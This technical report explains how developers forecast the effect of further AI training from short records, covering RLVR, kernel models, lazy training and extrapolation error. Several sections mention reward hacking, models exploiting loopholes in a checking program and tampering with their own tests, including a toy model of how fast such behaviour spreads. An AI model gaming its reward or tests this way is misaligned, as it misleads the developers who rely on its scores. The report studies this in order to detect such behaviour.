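# Predicting how a trained AI system responds to further optimisation from short training records

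## What is being predicted, and from what

Training changes an AI model through a long series of small adjustments. Developers often have to estimate, from a short record of the early adjustments, what much more of the same optimisation would do to the model. The record may cover only the first part of a run that will last for weeks, or a few rounds of picking the best of several versions and building on it.

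Suppose a developer is training a language model to solve mathematics problems, and the run has reached step 50 of a planned 1,000. Accuracy on held-out problems has risen from 30 to 32 per cent. The developer wants to predict the accuracy at step 1,000 and whether the model will have picked up unwanted habits by then.

### Steps, checkpoints and scores

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next token (a fragment of text) is. Each training step updates the weights once. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method in this example, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. A program marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the correct ones more probable and answers like the wrong ones less probable. *The Art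 of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard batch of 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 marked answers.

How hard an answer pushes on the weights depends on the other answers to the same problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, turns the mark $r_i$ of answer $i$ into

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

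where the mean and standard deviation run over the group of answers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct one then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing. So a step is not a fixed dose: two steps with identical settings can push the model by different amounts, depending on what it can already do.

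A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one moment of training. Checkpoints are more useful than a log of scores because the developer can go back to one and measure something nobody thought to measure at the time.

The program's mark is a proxy score, the score that training optimises. The true score measures what the developer wants, which here is something like sound reasoning on problems of this kind. The two differ even in mathematics. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that leading RLVR algorithms assign credit solely on the final answer, so correct steps can lose credit when a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and wrong steps can gain credit when the model corrects itself before answering. With enough optimisation, the true score can fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

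The developer may also want to know how far the model has moved, whatever its scores. The usual measure is KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which compares the trained model $\pi$ with the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, we sample answers $y$ from the trained model and average the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for each answer to the starting model's. The divergence is zero if the models are identical. If the starting model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and the trained model does so 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.02 in natural-log units. If the trained model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, it is 0.37. The second shift in probability is four times as large as the first, but the divergence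 is about eighteen times as large, so whether the model's response to training looks like a straight line depends a good deal on the measure used. Many training set-ups penalise this divergence to keep the model from drifting, but Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out of their base algorithm.

Optimisation pressure, or pressure, is the amount of training or selection that a system undergoes. Researchers can measure it in steps, computing time, rounds of selection or KL divergence from the starting model. The response is the change that a given amount of pressure produces in a stated quantity. The quantity has to be stated because weights, outputs, scores and behaviours may not change in the same way. A short record is a set of measurements that covers only the early part of the range of pressure in the forecast, so a record of 50,000 hours of computing is short if the forecast is for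 100,000.

The horizon is how far the forecast reaches beyond the last observation or beyond an intervention. In the example it is 950 steps, and the total pressure at the end is 20 times what the record covers, which is a lot by the standard of published forecasts. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor) and checked it at 100,000, twice as far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that extrapolation in mathematics was highly reliable up to twice the compute, with more variation on coding and planning tasks. Wang and colleagues projected a model's weights forward from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on a mathematics test was highest when they projected to about step 900, three times the record, and fell for targets further out. Researchers have still tried to extrapolate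 from the first 50 steps of a run.

### Why developers want the forecast

Long training runs take a lot of compute. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues, on a model with 8 billion weights, took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, and their whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A developer who can forecast a run's final result from its early part doesn't have to run every candidate method to its limit. Early scores alone are a poor guide to which method to keep, because the same study found that methods that look better on a small compute budget can turn out worse on a large one. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) says the main use of such forecasts is choosing which algorithm to run much longer.

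The other reason is safety. In August 2026 OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's aim to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". (Alignment is roughly the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend.) The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a demand for stronger evidence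 of aligned behaviour throughout training, and for a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

Anyone deciding whether a training run may continue has evidence only from the training done so far. The decision is about future steps, so it involves a forecast, even if nobody writes it down.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

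A developer who asks what more training will do may be asking how the current run will continue with the same data, algorithm and settings. This is the easiest version of the question to answer, because the record is an early part of the curve the developer wants to extend.

A single run at one setting does not show how the same system would respond to stronger or different optimisation, such as a larger batch, a new reward or a higher learning rate (the setting that scales the size of each update). In the example, accuracy has gained 0.04 percentage points per step at the present learning rate, but doubling the learning rate could double the speed of learning, leave it unchanged or make training fail. Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from one millionth to ten millionths. Training became less stable, and accuracy on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition,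 dropped by roughly 30 per cent. The weights still moved in nearly straight lines, so the shape of their path did not indicate the damage. To forecast the effect of a changed setting, the developer has to vary that setting and measure what happens, or have a theory that relates one setting to another.

The developer may also want to forecast a quantity that nobody recorded. For example, the log may contain accuracy in mathematics, while the developer is worried about coding ability or how often the model tampers with its own tests. The forecast then needs a link between the recorded and unrecorded quantities, and evidence for that link has to come from outside the log. In the standard run that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline, the score on AIME24, a mathematics test, rose from 0.317 to 0.383 between steps 200 and 1,200, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from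 0.271 to 0.286. Someone who had logged only the mathematics score and assumed that coding would gain as many points would have predicted more than four times the actual gain. Some of that gain may also be noise, because the coding score averages only four attempts per problem. Such links do sometimes hold. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems, and found a consistent trend on AIME24 too.

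### The inference as an argument

The procedure is much the same in each case. The developer assumes a shape for the response, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off, fits it to the record, and reads off the value at the horizon. The developer then concludes that the quantity that matters will be close to this value. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The record fixes the parameters. This is false if two sets of parameter values fit the record about equally well but give different values at the horizon.
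2. The assumed shape holds over the forecast range. This is false if the response bends or levels off where the assumed shape does not.
3. The parameters stay constant. This is false if a coefficient estimated from the record, such as the gain per unit of pressure, has a different value later in the run.
4. No new mechanism takes over. This is false if something that played no part in the record, such as a way of fooling the checking program, becomes the main source of further change.
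5. The recorded quantity stands for the one that matters. This is false if the two do not move together over the forecast range.

In the running example, the choice of shape alone leaves the answer wide open. A straight line from 30 per cent at step 0 through 32 per cent at step 50 reaches 70 per cent at step 1,000. Now take a curve that levels off,

$$y(t) = 30 + 9.04\,(1 - e^{-t/200})$$

where $t$ is the step and $y$ the percentage correct. It passes through the same two points and reaches 39 per cent. At step 25, halfway through the record, the line and the curve differ by 0.06 of a percentage point.

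General knowledge about such runs narrows this down only partly. Interconnects describes the usual shape as a quick rise followed by slow saturation, often with about 80 per cent of the gain in the first few steps. A straight line through that early stretch would overshoot badly. Khatri and colleagues, who plot performance against the logarithm of compute, describe gains that start slowly, accelerate through a middle range and then flatten. If the first 50 steps belong to the slow start, a straight line could undershoot. The record may not include the flattening at all, since *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the plateau typically appears only in a late stage, far beyond what most developers with limited compute ever reach.

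A fifty-step record may contain no usable data. Khatri and colleagues got more stable fits by leaving out the earliest part of training, usually about the first 1,500 GPU-hours. At the average GPU-hours per step of their longest run, that is about 110 steps, more than twice the developer's whole record. They also measured accuracy on held-out problems only once every 100 steps. On that schedule, this developer would have had no measurements after the start.

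A developer can test the first premise on the record itself by checking whether other parameter values also fit. The premises about shape, constancy and new mechanisms concern training that has not happened yet, so support for them has to come from theory or from other runs that went further. The strength of the evidence from other runs depends on how similar they are to the current one. This evidence is weaker for the largest runs, because no earlier run was the same size.

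Drifting parameters and a new mechanism can look alike in a plot of scores, since either may change the slope, but they call for different remedies. If the gain per step shrinks because the model now solves most of the training problems every time, the developer can in principle measure the shrinkage and include it in the forecast. But the first 50 steps may contain no trace of a loophole that the model finds at step 400. OpenAI cites a related difficulty, "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", as an obstacle to making safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

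Such a loophole would also stop the recorded score from tracking the one that matters. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers using reinforcement learning often observe reward hacking, in which agents complete tasks in risky, unintended ways that earn higher rewards. A forecast of the reward could then be accurate and still mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast of good behaviour. A developer who only wants to predict the recorded score does not need the fifth premise, but most safety questions depend on it.

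A forecast can be right even when its premises are false, because errors can cancel. For example, a straight line that misses an acceleration and then a levelling-off can still land near the right value. One successful forecast is therefore fairly weak evidence that its premises were true, and the errors may no longer cancel if a developer extends the forecast from step 1,000 to step 2,000.

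## The linear model with constant parameters

The straight line in the mathematics example came from two accuracy measurements. A developer who has the model's weights can instead get the slope from calculus, and also estimate how far the line will stay accurate.

### The straight-line model

Write $w$ for the list of all the weights and $L(w)$ for the loss, the number that training lowers. In reinforcement learning the loss is in effect minus the average reward. Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, makes the update

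$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla L(w_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Now take any property $f(w)$ that varies smoothly with the weights. The probability of a correct answer qualifies. A pass-or-fail mark on the model's single most probable answer doesn't, because it jumps. Expanding $f$ around the starting weights gives

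$$f(w_1) - f(w_0) = -\eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L^{\top} H_f\,\nabla L + \dots$$

The first-order term is minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. If the inner product is positive, a small step that lowers the loss also lowers the property. If it is zero, the step leaves the property almost unchanged. The second-order term contains $H_f$, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, and measures how much $f$ curves in the direction of the step.

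Over many steps there is another source of bending, because the gradient of the loss changes as the weights move. For $n$ small steps, with $s = \eta n$ as the total pressure,

$$f(s) \approx f_0 - a\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)\,s^2$$

$$a = \nabla f\cdot\nabla L,\qquad b = \nabla L^{\top} H_f\,\nabla L,\qquad c = \nabla f^{\top} H_L\,\nabla L$$

with every derivative taken at the starting weights. The straight-line model keeps $-as$ and drops the rest. Its error stays below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the predicted change roughly as long as

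$$s < \frac{2\varepsilon\,|a|}{|b + c|}$$

This is only a rough guide, since the expansion has further terms that may matter sooner. It implies that when $a$ is close to zero, the line predicts almost no change in the property, but that prediction is reliable only over a very short range and so offers little reassurance.

The developer can compute $a$, $b$ and $c$ at a single checkpoint without fitting a curve. This settles the first premise of the inference, that the record fixes the parameters. It doesn't establish that the parameters stay constant, because all three describe only the neighbourhood of that checkpoint.

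### Price's equation for neural networks

The first-order term has a counterpart in genetics. Price's equation predicts how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. In a simplified continuous-time form, for a trait $x$, fitness $F$ and genes $g$, it reads

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (\nabla_g x)^{\top}\,\mathrm{cov}(g,g)\,\nabla_g F$$

A trait changes quickly if the genes that affect it also affect fitness and vary a lot in the population. For a network, let training run continuously, so that $dw/dt = -\nabla L$, and write $U = -L$ for the quantity that training raises. The chain rule then gives, for any smooth property $x(w)$,

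$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \nabla x\cdot\nabla U = \mathrm{ntcov}(x, U)$$

where "ntcov", short for neural tangent covariance, is just a name for the inner product of two gradients. For several properties $x_1, \dots, x_k$ these products form a matrix $C_{ij} = \nabla x_i\cdot\nabla x_j$. If $U$ depends on the weights only through those properties, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_j}$$

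The entries of $C$ describe how training that rewards one property changes the others. They can link recorded properties to unrecorded ones, which a log of scores cannot do. For example, a developer worried about test tampering could in principle compute the entry for tampering and mathematics accuracy at a checkpoint, even if nobody had logged tampering.

"Covariance" applies only loosely here, since a training run has one set of weights and no population. The identity matrix replaces $\mathrm{cov}(g,g)$, as if every weight were equally free to vary. *Fruit of Preterition* notes that the corresponding matrix in the breeder's equation of quantitative genetics is the same when mutation is equally likely in every direction. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and Adam as special cases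 of one process. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use, rescales each weight's step separately, so a different matrix belongs between the two gradients. A developer who uses the plain inner product will get the wrong slope.

The derivation also assumes infinitesimal steps and an exact gradient over all the data, but real training estimates the gradient from a batch. Random noise with covariance $\Sigma$ in this estimate adds $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_f\Sigma)$ to the average change in $f$ per step. A property can therefore drift under noisy training even if its gradient is orthogonal to the loss gradient.

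Even with those idealisations granted, Price's equation gives only the present rate of change. Suppose a model exploits a loophole in the checking program with probability $p$, earns reward 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, and a single weight $w$ controls the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

At $p = 0.01$ the rate is about 0.0001, and at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.0625, more than 600 times as fast. A straight line from the starting rate reaches 50 per cent at $t = 5{,}000$, but the exact solution reaches it at $t = 108$. For an error of 10 per cent in the predicted change, the second-order test allows the line only up to about $t = 10$, when $p$ has risen from 1 to 1.1 per cent. A real model has billions of weights, and its rare behaviours need not follow this formula. In this example, though, the coefficient changes simply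 because the behaviour becomes more common, without any new mechanism or change in the training set-up.

### How a step on one example changes the output on another

The properties that matter most for the next model are the network's own outputs. Take a network with a single number as output, $f(x)$ for input $x$, and train it on one example with target $y$ and squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The gradient of this loss is the error $f(x)-y$ times $\nabla f(x)$. By the first-order formula, the output on some other input $x'$ changes by

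$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,\big(f(x)-y\big),\qquad K(x',x) = \nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave $K$ its name. The kernel is large and positive when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so correcting one moves the other in the same direction. It is near zero when they depend on different weights.

Language models need a longer formula because they output probabilities for a whole vocabulary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), following work by Ren and Sutherland, writes the change in the log-probabilities for one prompt after a training step on another as a product of three matrices. The first is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the model's raw outputs. The second, the tangent kernel, relates this gradient to changes in the raw outputs for the other prompt, and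 the third converts those changes into changes in log-probability. The formula omits terms of order $\eta^2$. Answers of many tokens are more complicated, since each token depends on the ones before it, and the paper applies the formula only to the first token.

### The linear-dynamics model

With $N$ training examples, collect the errors in a list $e$ and the kernel values in an $N\times N$ matrix $K$. If all the examples push at once and training runs continuously, the errors obey

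$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K(t)\,e$$

This holds for any network under squared loss. It is hard to solve because $K$ depends on the weights, which are moving. The constant-parameter assumption replaces $K(t)$ with its starting value $K$, and then the equation has an exact solution. The matrix has $N$ special directions $v_i$ (eigenvectors), along each of which it acts as multiplication by a number $\lambda_i$. Split the starting errors into parts along these directions, with sizes $c_i$, and each part decays on its own:

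$$e(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}\,v_i$$

Each component shrinks at its own rate. A component with a large $\lambda$ vanishes early, and one with $\lambda = 0$ never shrinks, so the network may level off short of a perfect fit. When training is modelled in discrete steps rather than continuous time, each step multiplies component $i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta\lambda_i$ is above 2, the component grows in size with every step, which is one way raising the learning rate can make training fail.

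The solution extends to inputs outside the training set. In the form that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived, with $X$ for the training inputs and $y$ for their targets, the output on a new input $x$ is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Kt}\big)\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is available before training begins, so under this model a developer would need no training record, only the starting outputs and the starting kernel.

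This report uses "linear" in two senses. In the straight-line model, the response is proportional to the pressure, so twice as many steps produce twice the change. In the linear-dynamics model, the rate of change is proportional to the present error, so the curve levels off as the error shrinks. A saturating score is therefore not evidence against linear dynamics, though it does rule out a straight line. A straight path through the space of outputs does not imply constant speed either, because when the error consists of a single component, the outputs move directly towards the target but slow down exponentially.

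The word "linear" has a third use that can cause confusion. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a linearised network, which is linear in its weights, from a deep linear network, which is linear in its inputs. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together, so its training is nonlinear. It tends to learn the parts of a task one after another, and the formula with fixed rates does not apply.

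### An example with two components

Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel of a very wide network on 512 images of handwritten digits. The two largest rates were 0.0457 and 0.00108 per step at their learning rate. Suppose that the error on some training example starts at 10, with 4 units in the fast component and 6 in the slow one:

$$e(t) = 4\,e^{-0.0457t} + 6\,e^{-0.00108t}$$

The fast part halves every 15 steps and the slow part every 642. The starting slope is $4\times0.0457 + 6\times0.00108 = 0.189$ per step.

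| Step | Fast part | Slow part | Error | Straight line from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 5.97 | 9.15 | 9.05 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 5.68 | 6.09 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 2.04 | −179.28 |

The second-order test predicts that the line's estimate of the change will be off by 10 per cent after about 4.5 steps, which matches the table. By step 50 the line is too inaccurate to be useful.

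Linear dynamics with the correct rates gets every row right by construction, but a developer who has logged only the first 50 steps doesn't know those rates. The fast component accounts for 92 per cent of the improvement over those steps. A developer who assumed one decaying component above a constant floor could fit the errors at steps 0, 25 and 50 exactly, but would predict that the error levels off near 5.5. The true error at step 1,000 is 2.04 and still falling. Choosing correctly between a line and a saturating curve is therefore not enough, because a model of the right kind can still have too few components.

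### When the kernel stays nearly fixed

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel becomes constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. The proof covers any fixed stretch of training over which the size of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, added up over time, stays bounded, as it does for squared loss. With very many neurons, tiny changes to each weight can together change the output a lot while leaving the output's gradients with respect to the weights, which determine the kernel, almost unchanged.

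Real networks have finite width, so the linear model leaves some error. Lee and colleagues showed that with squared loss, a learning rate below a critical value and a large enough width $n$, the gap between a network and its linearised version stays of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training. Halving the gap would take about four times the width. In one of their experiments, a network with 1,024 channels per layer stayed close to its linearised version as it learned to classify all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

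Two findings are less encouraging for forecasts about language models. The gap grew with the size of the dataset, although more width could offset this. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting tokens, some outputs keep growing late in training, whereas squared loss would have settled them at a target. The gap then became much worse if the two versions had already diverged.

Width is only one route to a fixed kernel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the name lazy training for any run in which the real model and its linearised version stay close until training stops. Write $h$ for the model's outputs, $y^*$ for the targets, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ for the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For squared loss they derived the condition

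$$\kappa = \|h(w_0)-y^*\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

To fit its targets, the model must move its weights by a distance of roughly $\|h-y^*\|/\|Dh\|$. Over that distance, its derivatives change by about $\|D^2h\|$ times the distance, and $\kappa$ is this change divided by $\|Dh\|$. Training is lazy when $\kappa$ is small, because the model can then reach its targets before its derivatives change much. Starting close to the targets makes $\kappa$ smaller. So does multiplying the model's outputs by a large constant $\alpha$ while keeping the starting output near zero, which reduces $\kappa$ in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Almost any smooth model can be made lazy by this scaling, however narrow it is.

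Chizat and colleagues also bounded the gap between the two versions over a limited number of steps. The bound grows as the square of that number, so extending the forecast from 50 steps to 1,000 multiplies the bound by 400. The real gap can be much smaller. For squared loss and a large enough $\alpha$, they proved a separate bound that does not grow with time, provided the model has enough free weights to fit every target.

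The proofs look circular, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lays out. They assume that the kernel is stable, deduce that the weights move little, and then use the small movement and the width to justify the stable kernel. The argument is valid because the movement it allows is smaller than the movement that would upset the kernel. For a developer, this means that once the weights have moved far enough to change the kernel, the argument no longer shows that they will stay near their starting values.

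A short record is poor evidence for lazy training. Chizat and colleagues note that the paths of a model and its linearised version are, in general, close at the beginning of training. They stay close to the end only if training is lazy. Agreement over the first 50 steps is therefore expected whether or not the kernel later changes, and it gives no information about which will happen.

### Why learning new features breaks the model

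The gradients $\nabla f(x)$ at the start of training act as a fixed set of features, the aspects of an input that the network can base its answer on. Lazy training reweights these features without changing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the kernel of a two-layer network includes directions for the hidden weights, so it is richer than the kernel of a network that trains only its last layer. Those directions also barely move during lazy training.

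Networks in ordinary use do change their features during training. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* gives the examples of intermediate neurons that come to respond to curves, elements of grammar or cats. It also argues from transfer learning, in which a network is trained on one task and then adapted to another with less data. If the kernel stayed at its starting value, training on the first task could not supply new features for the second. Developers rely on transfer learning because it works, which is strong evidence that the first stage of training is not lazy.

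When features change, the gradients and every entry of $K$ change too. The rates $\lambda_i$ shift and the directions $v_i$ rotate, so errors that used to decay separately start to mix. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the kernel as evolving toward the target function during feature learning. The error components that matter for the task would then decay faster, and a forecast based on the starting rates would be too pessimistic.

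Chizat and colleagues measured how much performance depends on leaving the lazy regime. They trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the outputs scaled up by ten million to force linearised behaviour. Linearising lowered test accuracy from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for ResNet. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of feature learning, because the linearised networks also fitted their training data badly, with training accuracies of 61.0 and 55.0 per cent. The paper attributes this poor fit to error components with very small rates. In earlier work, a linearised network designed to avoid that problem was still well below the normal networks, at 77.4 per cent.

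These results seem to conflict with the close agreement that Lee and colleagues found on the same images, but the two papers addressed different questions. Lee and colleagues chose wide networks and small learning rates and showed that such networks behave like linear models, whereas Chizat and colleagues showed that networks tuned for accuracy usually do not. Lee and colleagues also acknowledged that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual view that lazy networks learn no features, and proposes a definition under which features evolve even when individual neurons stay fixed. For forecasting, whether the kernel is constant matters more than how feature learning is defined.

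The developer in the running example starts with a pretrained model, which already has useful features and is much nearer its targets than a model trained from scratch, so $\kappa$ could be small. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. When they posed a task as filling in a missing word, which resembles pretraining, fine-tuning often behaved as a fixed kernel would predict. Simon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linearised. But Malladi, Wettig and colleagues were partly trying to explain how models with 100 million or more weights can learn from a few dozen examples, and a long reinforcement-learning run is a much larger intervention. The nearly straight weight paths that Wang and colleagues observed in RLVR are compatible with lazy training but do not establish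 it, since weights can move in a straight line while the gradients change.

A weaker assumption may be more realistic. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found only the relative influence of one example on others to be roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning. In the idealised case where the whole kernel keeps its proportions and changes only in overall size, $K(t) = g(t)K$, the solution becomes

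$$e(t) = \sum_i c_i\,e^{-\lambda_i\tau(t)}\,v_i,\qquad \tau(t) = \int_0^t g(u)\,du$$

The components and the ratios of their rates stay the same, and only the overall speed changes. A developer could then predict the order in which the errors will shrink, and what the model's other outputs will look like when a given error has halved. To predict the step at which that error halves, the developer would also need to know $g$ over the rest of the run.

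## What a short record can identify

A developer who has only a log of scores must estimate the sizes and rates of the components in the linear-dynamics model. The estimate can fail even if the model's form is exactly right and its parameters never change.

### Two ceilings that fit the same record

Suppose the fast components have died away and one slow component remains. The further gain in accuracy after $t$ steps is then

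$$y(t) = A\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $A$ is the size of the component and also the ceiling of the gain. The time constant $\tau$ is the number of steps in which the remaining gap shrinks to 37 per cent of its value. Compare a run with a ceiling of 0.2 and a time constant of 2,000 steps with one where both numbers are twice as large.

| Step | $A=0.2$, $\tau=2{,}000$ | $A=0.4$, $\tau=4{,}000$ | Difference |
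|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0190 | 0.0195 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0787 | 0.0885 | 0.0098 |
| 2,000 | 0.1264 | 0.1574 | 0.0310 |
| Final value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After 200 steps the runs are a twentieth of a percentage point apart, but they will end 20 points apart. Expanding the exponential shows why:

$$y(t) = \frac{A}{\tau}\,t - \frac{A}{2\tau^2}\,t^2 + \dots$$

A short record can identify the initial rate but not the ceiling. The initial rate is the first coefficient, 0.0001 per step in both runs. The ceiling has a separate effect only through the second term, which reduces the gain at step 200 by about 5 per cent in one run and 2.5 per cent in the other. Other pairs of ceiling and time constant with the same ratio fit just as well. For example, a ceiling of 0.7, the most that a model starting at 30 per cent could gain, with a time constant of 7,000 gives a gain of 0.0197 at step 200.

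More careful measurement is of limited help. A developer would have to mark nearly four million independent answers to make the difference at step 200 equal to two standard errors, and that figure assumes the initial rate is known. If the first run's time constant is 1,949 instead of 2,000, its curve meets the other one at step 200 and stays within about 0.00013 of it before then.

### How the error grows with the horizon

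The effect of noise is easiest to calculate for a straight line. Suppose the developer measures accuracy at steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$, each time with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and fits a line by least squares. If the true response is also a line, the standard error of the forecast at step $t^*$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}(t^*) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

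where $\bar t$ is the average of the measured steps. The first term comes from error in the overall level and the second from error in the slope, which matters more the further the line extends.

Take 20 measurements, at steps 10, 20 and so on up to 200, and a forecast for step 2,000, ten times the window. The average step is 105 and the sum of squares is 66,500, so the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{0.05 + 54.0}$, or about 7 times the noise of a single point. For many equally spaced points and a forecast at $k$ times the window, the formula is close to

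$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + 12\,(k-\tfrac12)^2}{n}}$$

With 20 measurements, this gives an error of $1.2\sigma$ at twice the window and $15\sigma$ at twenty times the window, which is the horizon in the running example. The developer would need nearly 1,100 measurements to bring the error at ten times the window down to $\sigma$.

If $\sigma$ is half a percentage point, roughly the noise in a score from 8,700 independent answers, the forecast for step 2,000 has a standard error of 3.7 points. This covers only noise, and fitting the wrong shape can cause a larger error. A line fitted to perfect measurements of the run with the 0.2 ceiling forecasts a gain of 19.0 points at step 2,000, but the true gain is 12.6.

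If the developer fits the correct curve instead, they must also estimate the bending coefficient, $A/2\tau^2$. With the same 20 measurements, the standard error of that estimate is more than nine times the coefficient's true value, even if the starting accuracy is known exactly, so the developer could not tell from the fit whether the curve bends down or up.

### Correlated noise and single seeds

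The formula assumes independent errors, so it tends to understate the forecast error for a training run. Each checkpoint is trained from the weights of the one before, so an unlucky batch can lower several measurements in a row. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the forecast error at ten times the window rises from about $7\sigma$ to about $11\sigma$. In a long record, $n$ measurements with a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours are equivalent to only about $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones.

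The developer may not notice the problem, because a fitted line absorbs some of the slow random shifts as slope and makes the remaining scatter look too small. In the extreme case where these shifts never fade and measurement is otherwise perfect, evaluating more often within the same window does not improve the slope estimate, because the best estimate uses only the first and last points.

A single run also cannot show how much the slope would change with another random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data. The scatter around the run's curve does not measure this variation, which matters when the developer wants to forecast a later run or choose between two methods. If slopes vary between seeds by 10 per cent, a gain of 20 points at step 2,000 varies by 2 points from run to run, however precise the measurements are.

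Results vary with the random seed much more in some settings than in others. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted exponents for how fast the error of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, falls with scale. With three seeds, the 90 per cent interval for the exponent ran from 0.32 to 0.33 in one setting and from 0.05 to 0.29 in another. Three seeds are very few for estimating an interval, so even the narrow one deserves some caution.

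### The exponent depends on the assumed floor

So far the developer has known the right form. In practice the form is a guess, and the usual guess for a loss is a power law,

$$L(C) = a + e\,C^{-f}$$

where $C$ is compute, $a$ is the floor that the loss approaches, $e$ sets the overall size, and the exponent $f$ determines how fast the excess over the floor shrinks. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess by $10^{-f}$. Researchers typically fit this curve to the final losses of a series of ever larger runs, but the floor is as hard to pin down as the ceiling was above.

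Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted the curve to language models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Their compute ranged from about 0.01 to 200 petaflop-hours, where one petaflop-hour is 3.6 billion billion operations. They repeated the fit with different upper limits on the floor. With the tightest limit the exponent was 0.048, and with the loosest it was 0.074. The fitted parameters imply the following losses:

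| Compute (petaflop-hours) | $a=0.013$, $f=0.048$ | $a=1.046$, $f=0.074$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| 200 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| 2,000,000 | 1.61 | 1.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 1.05 |

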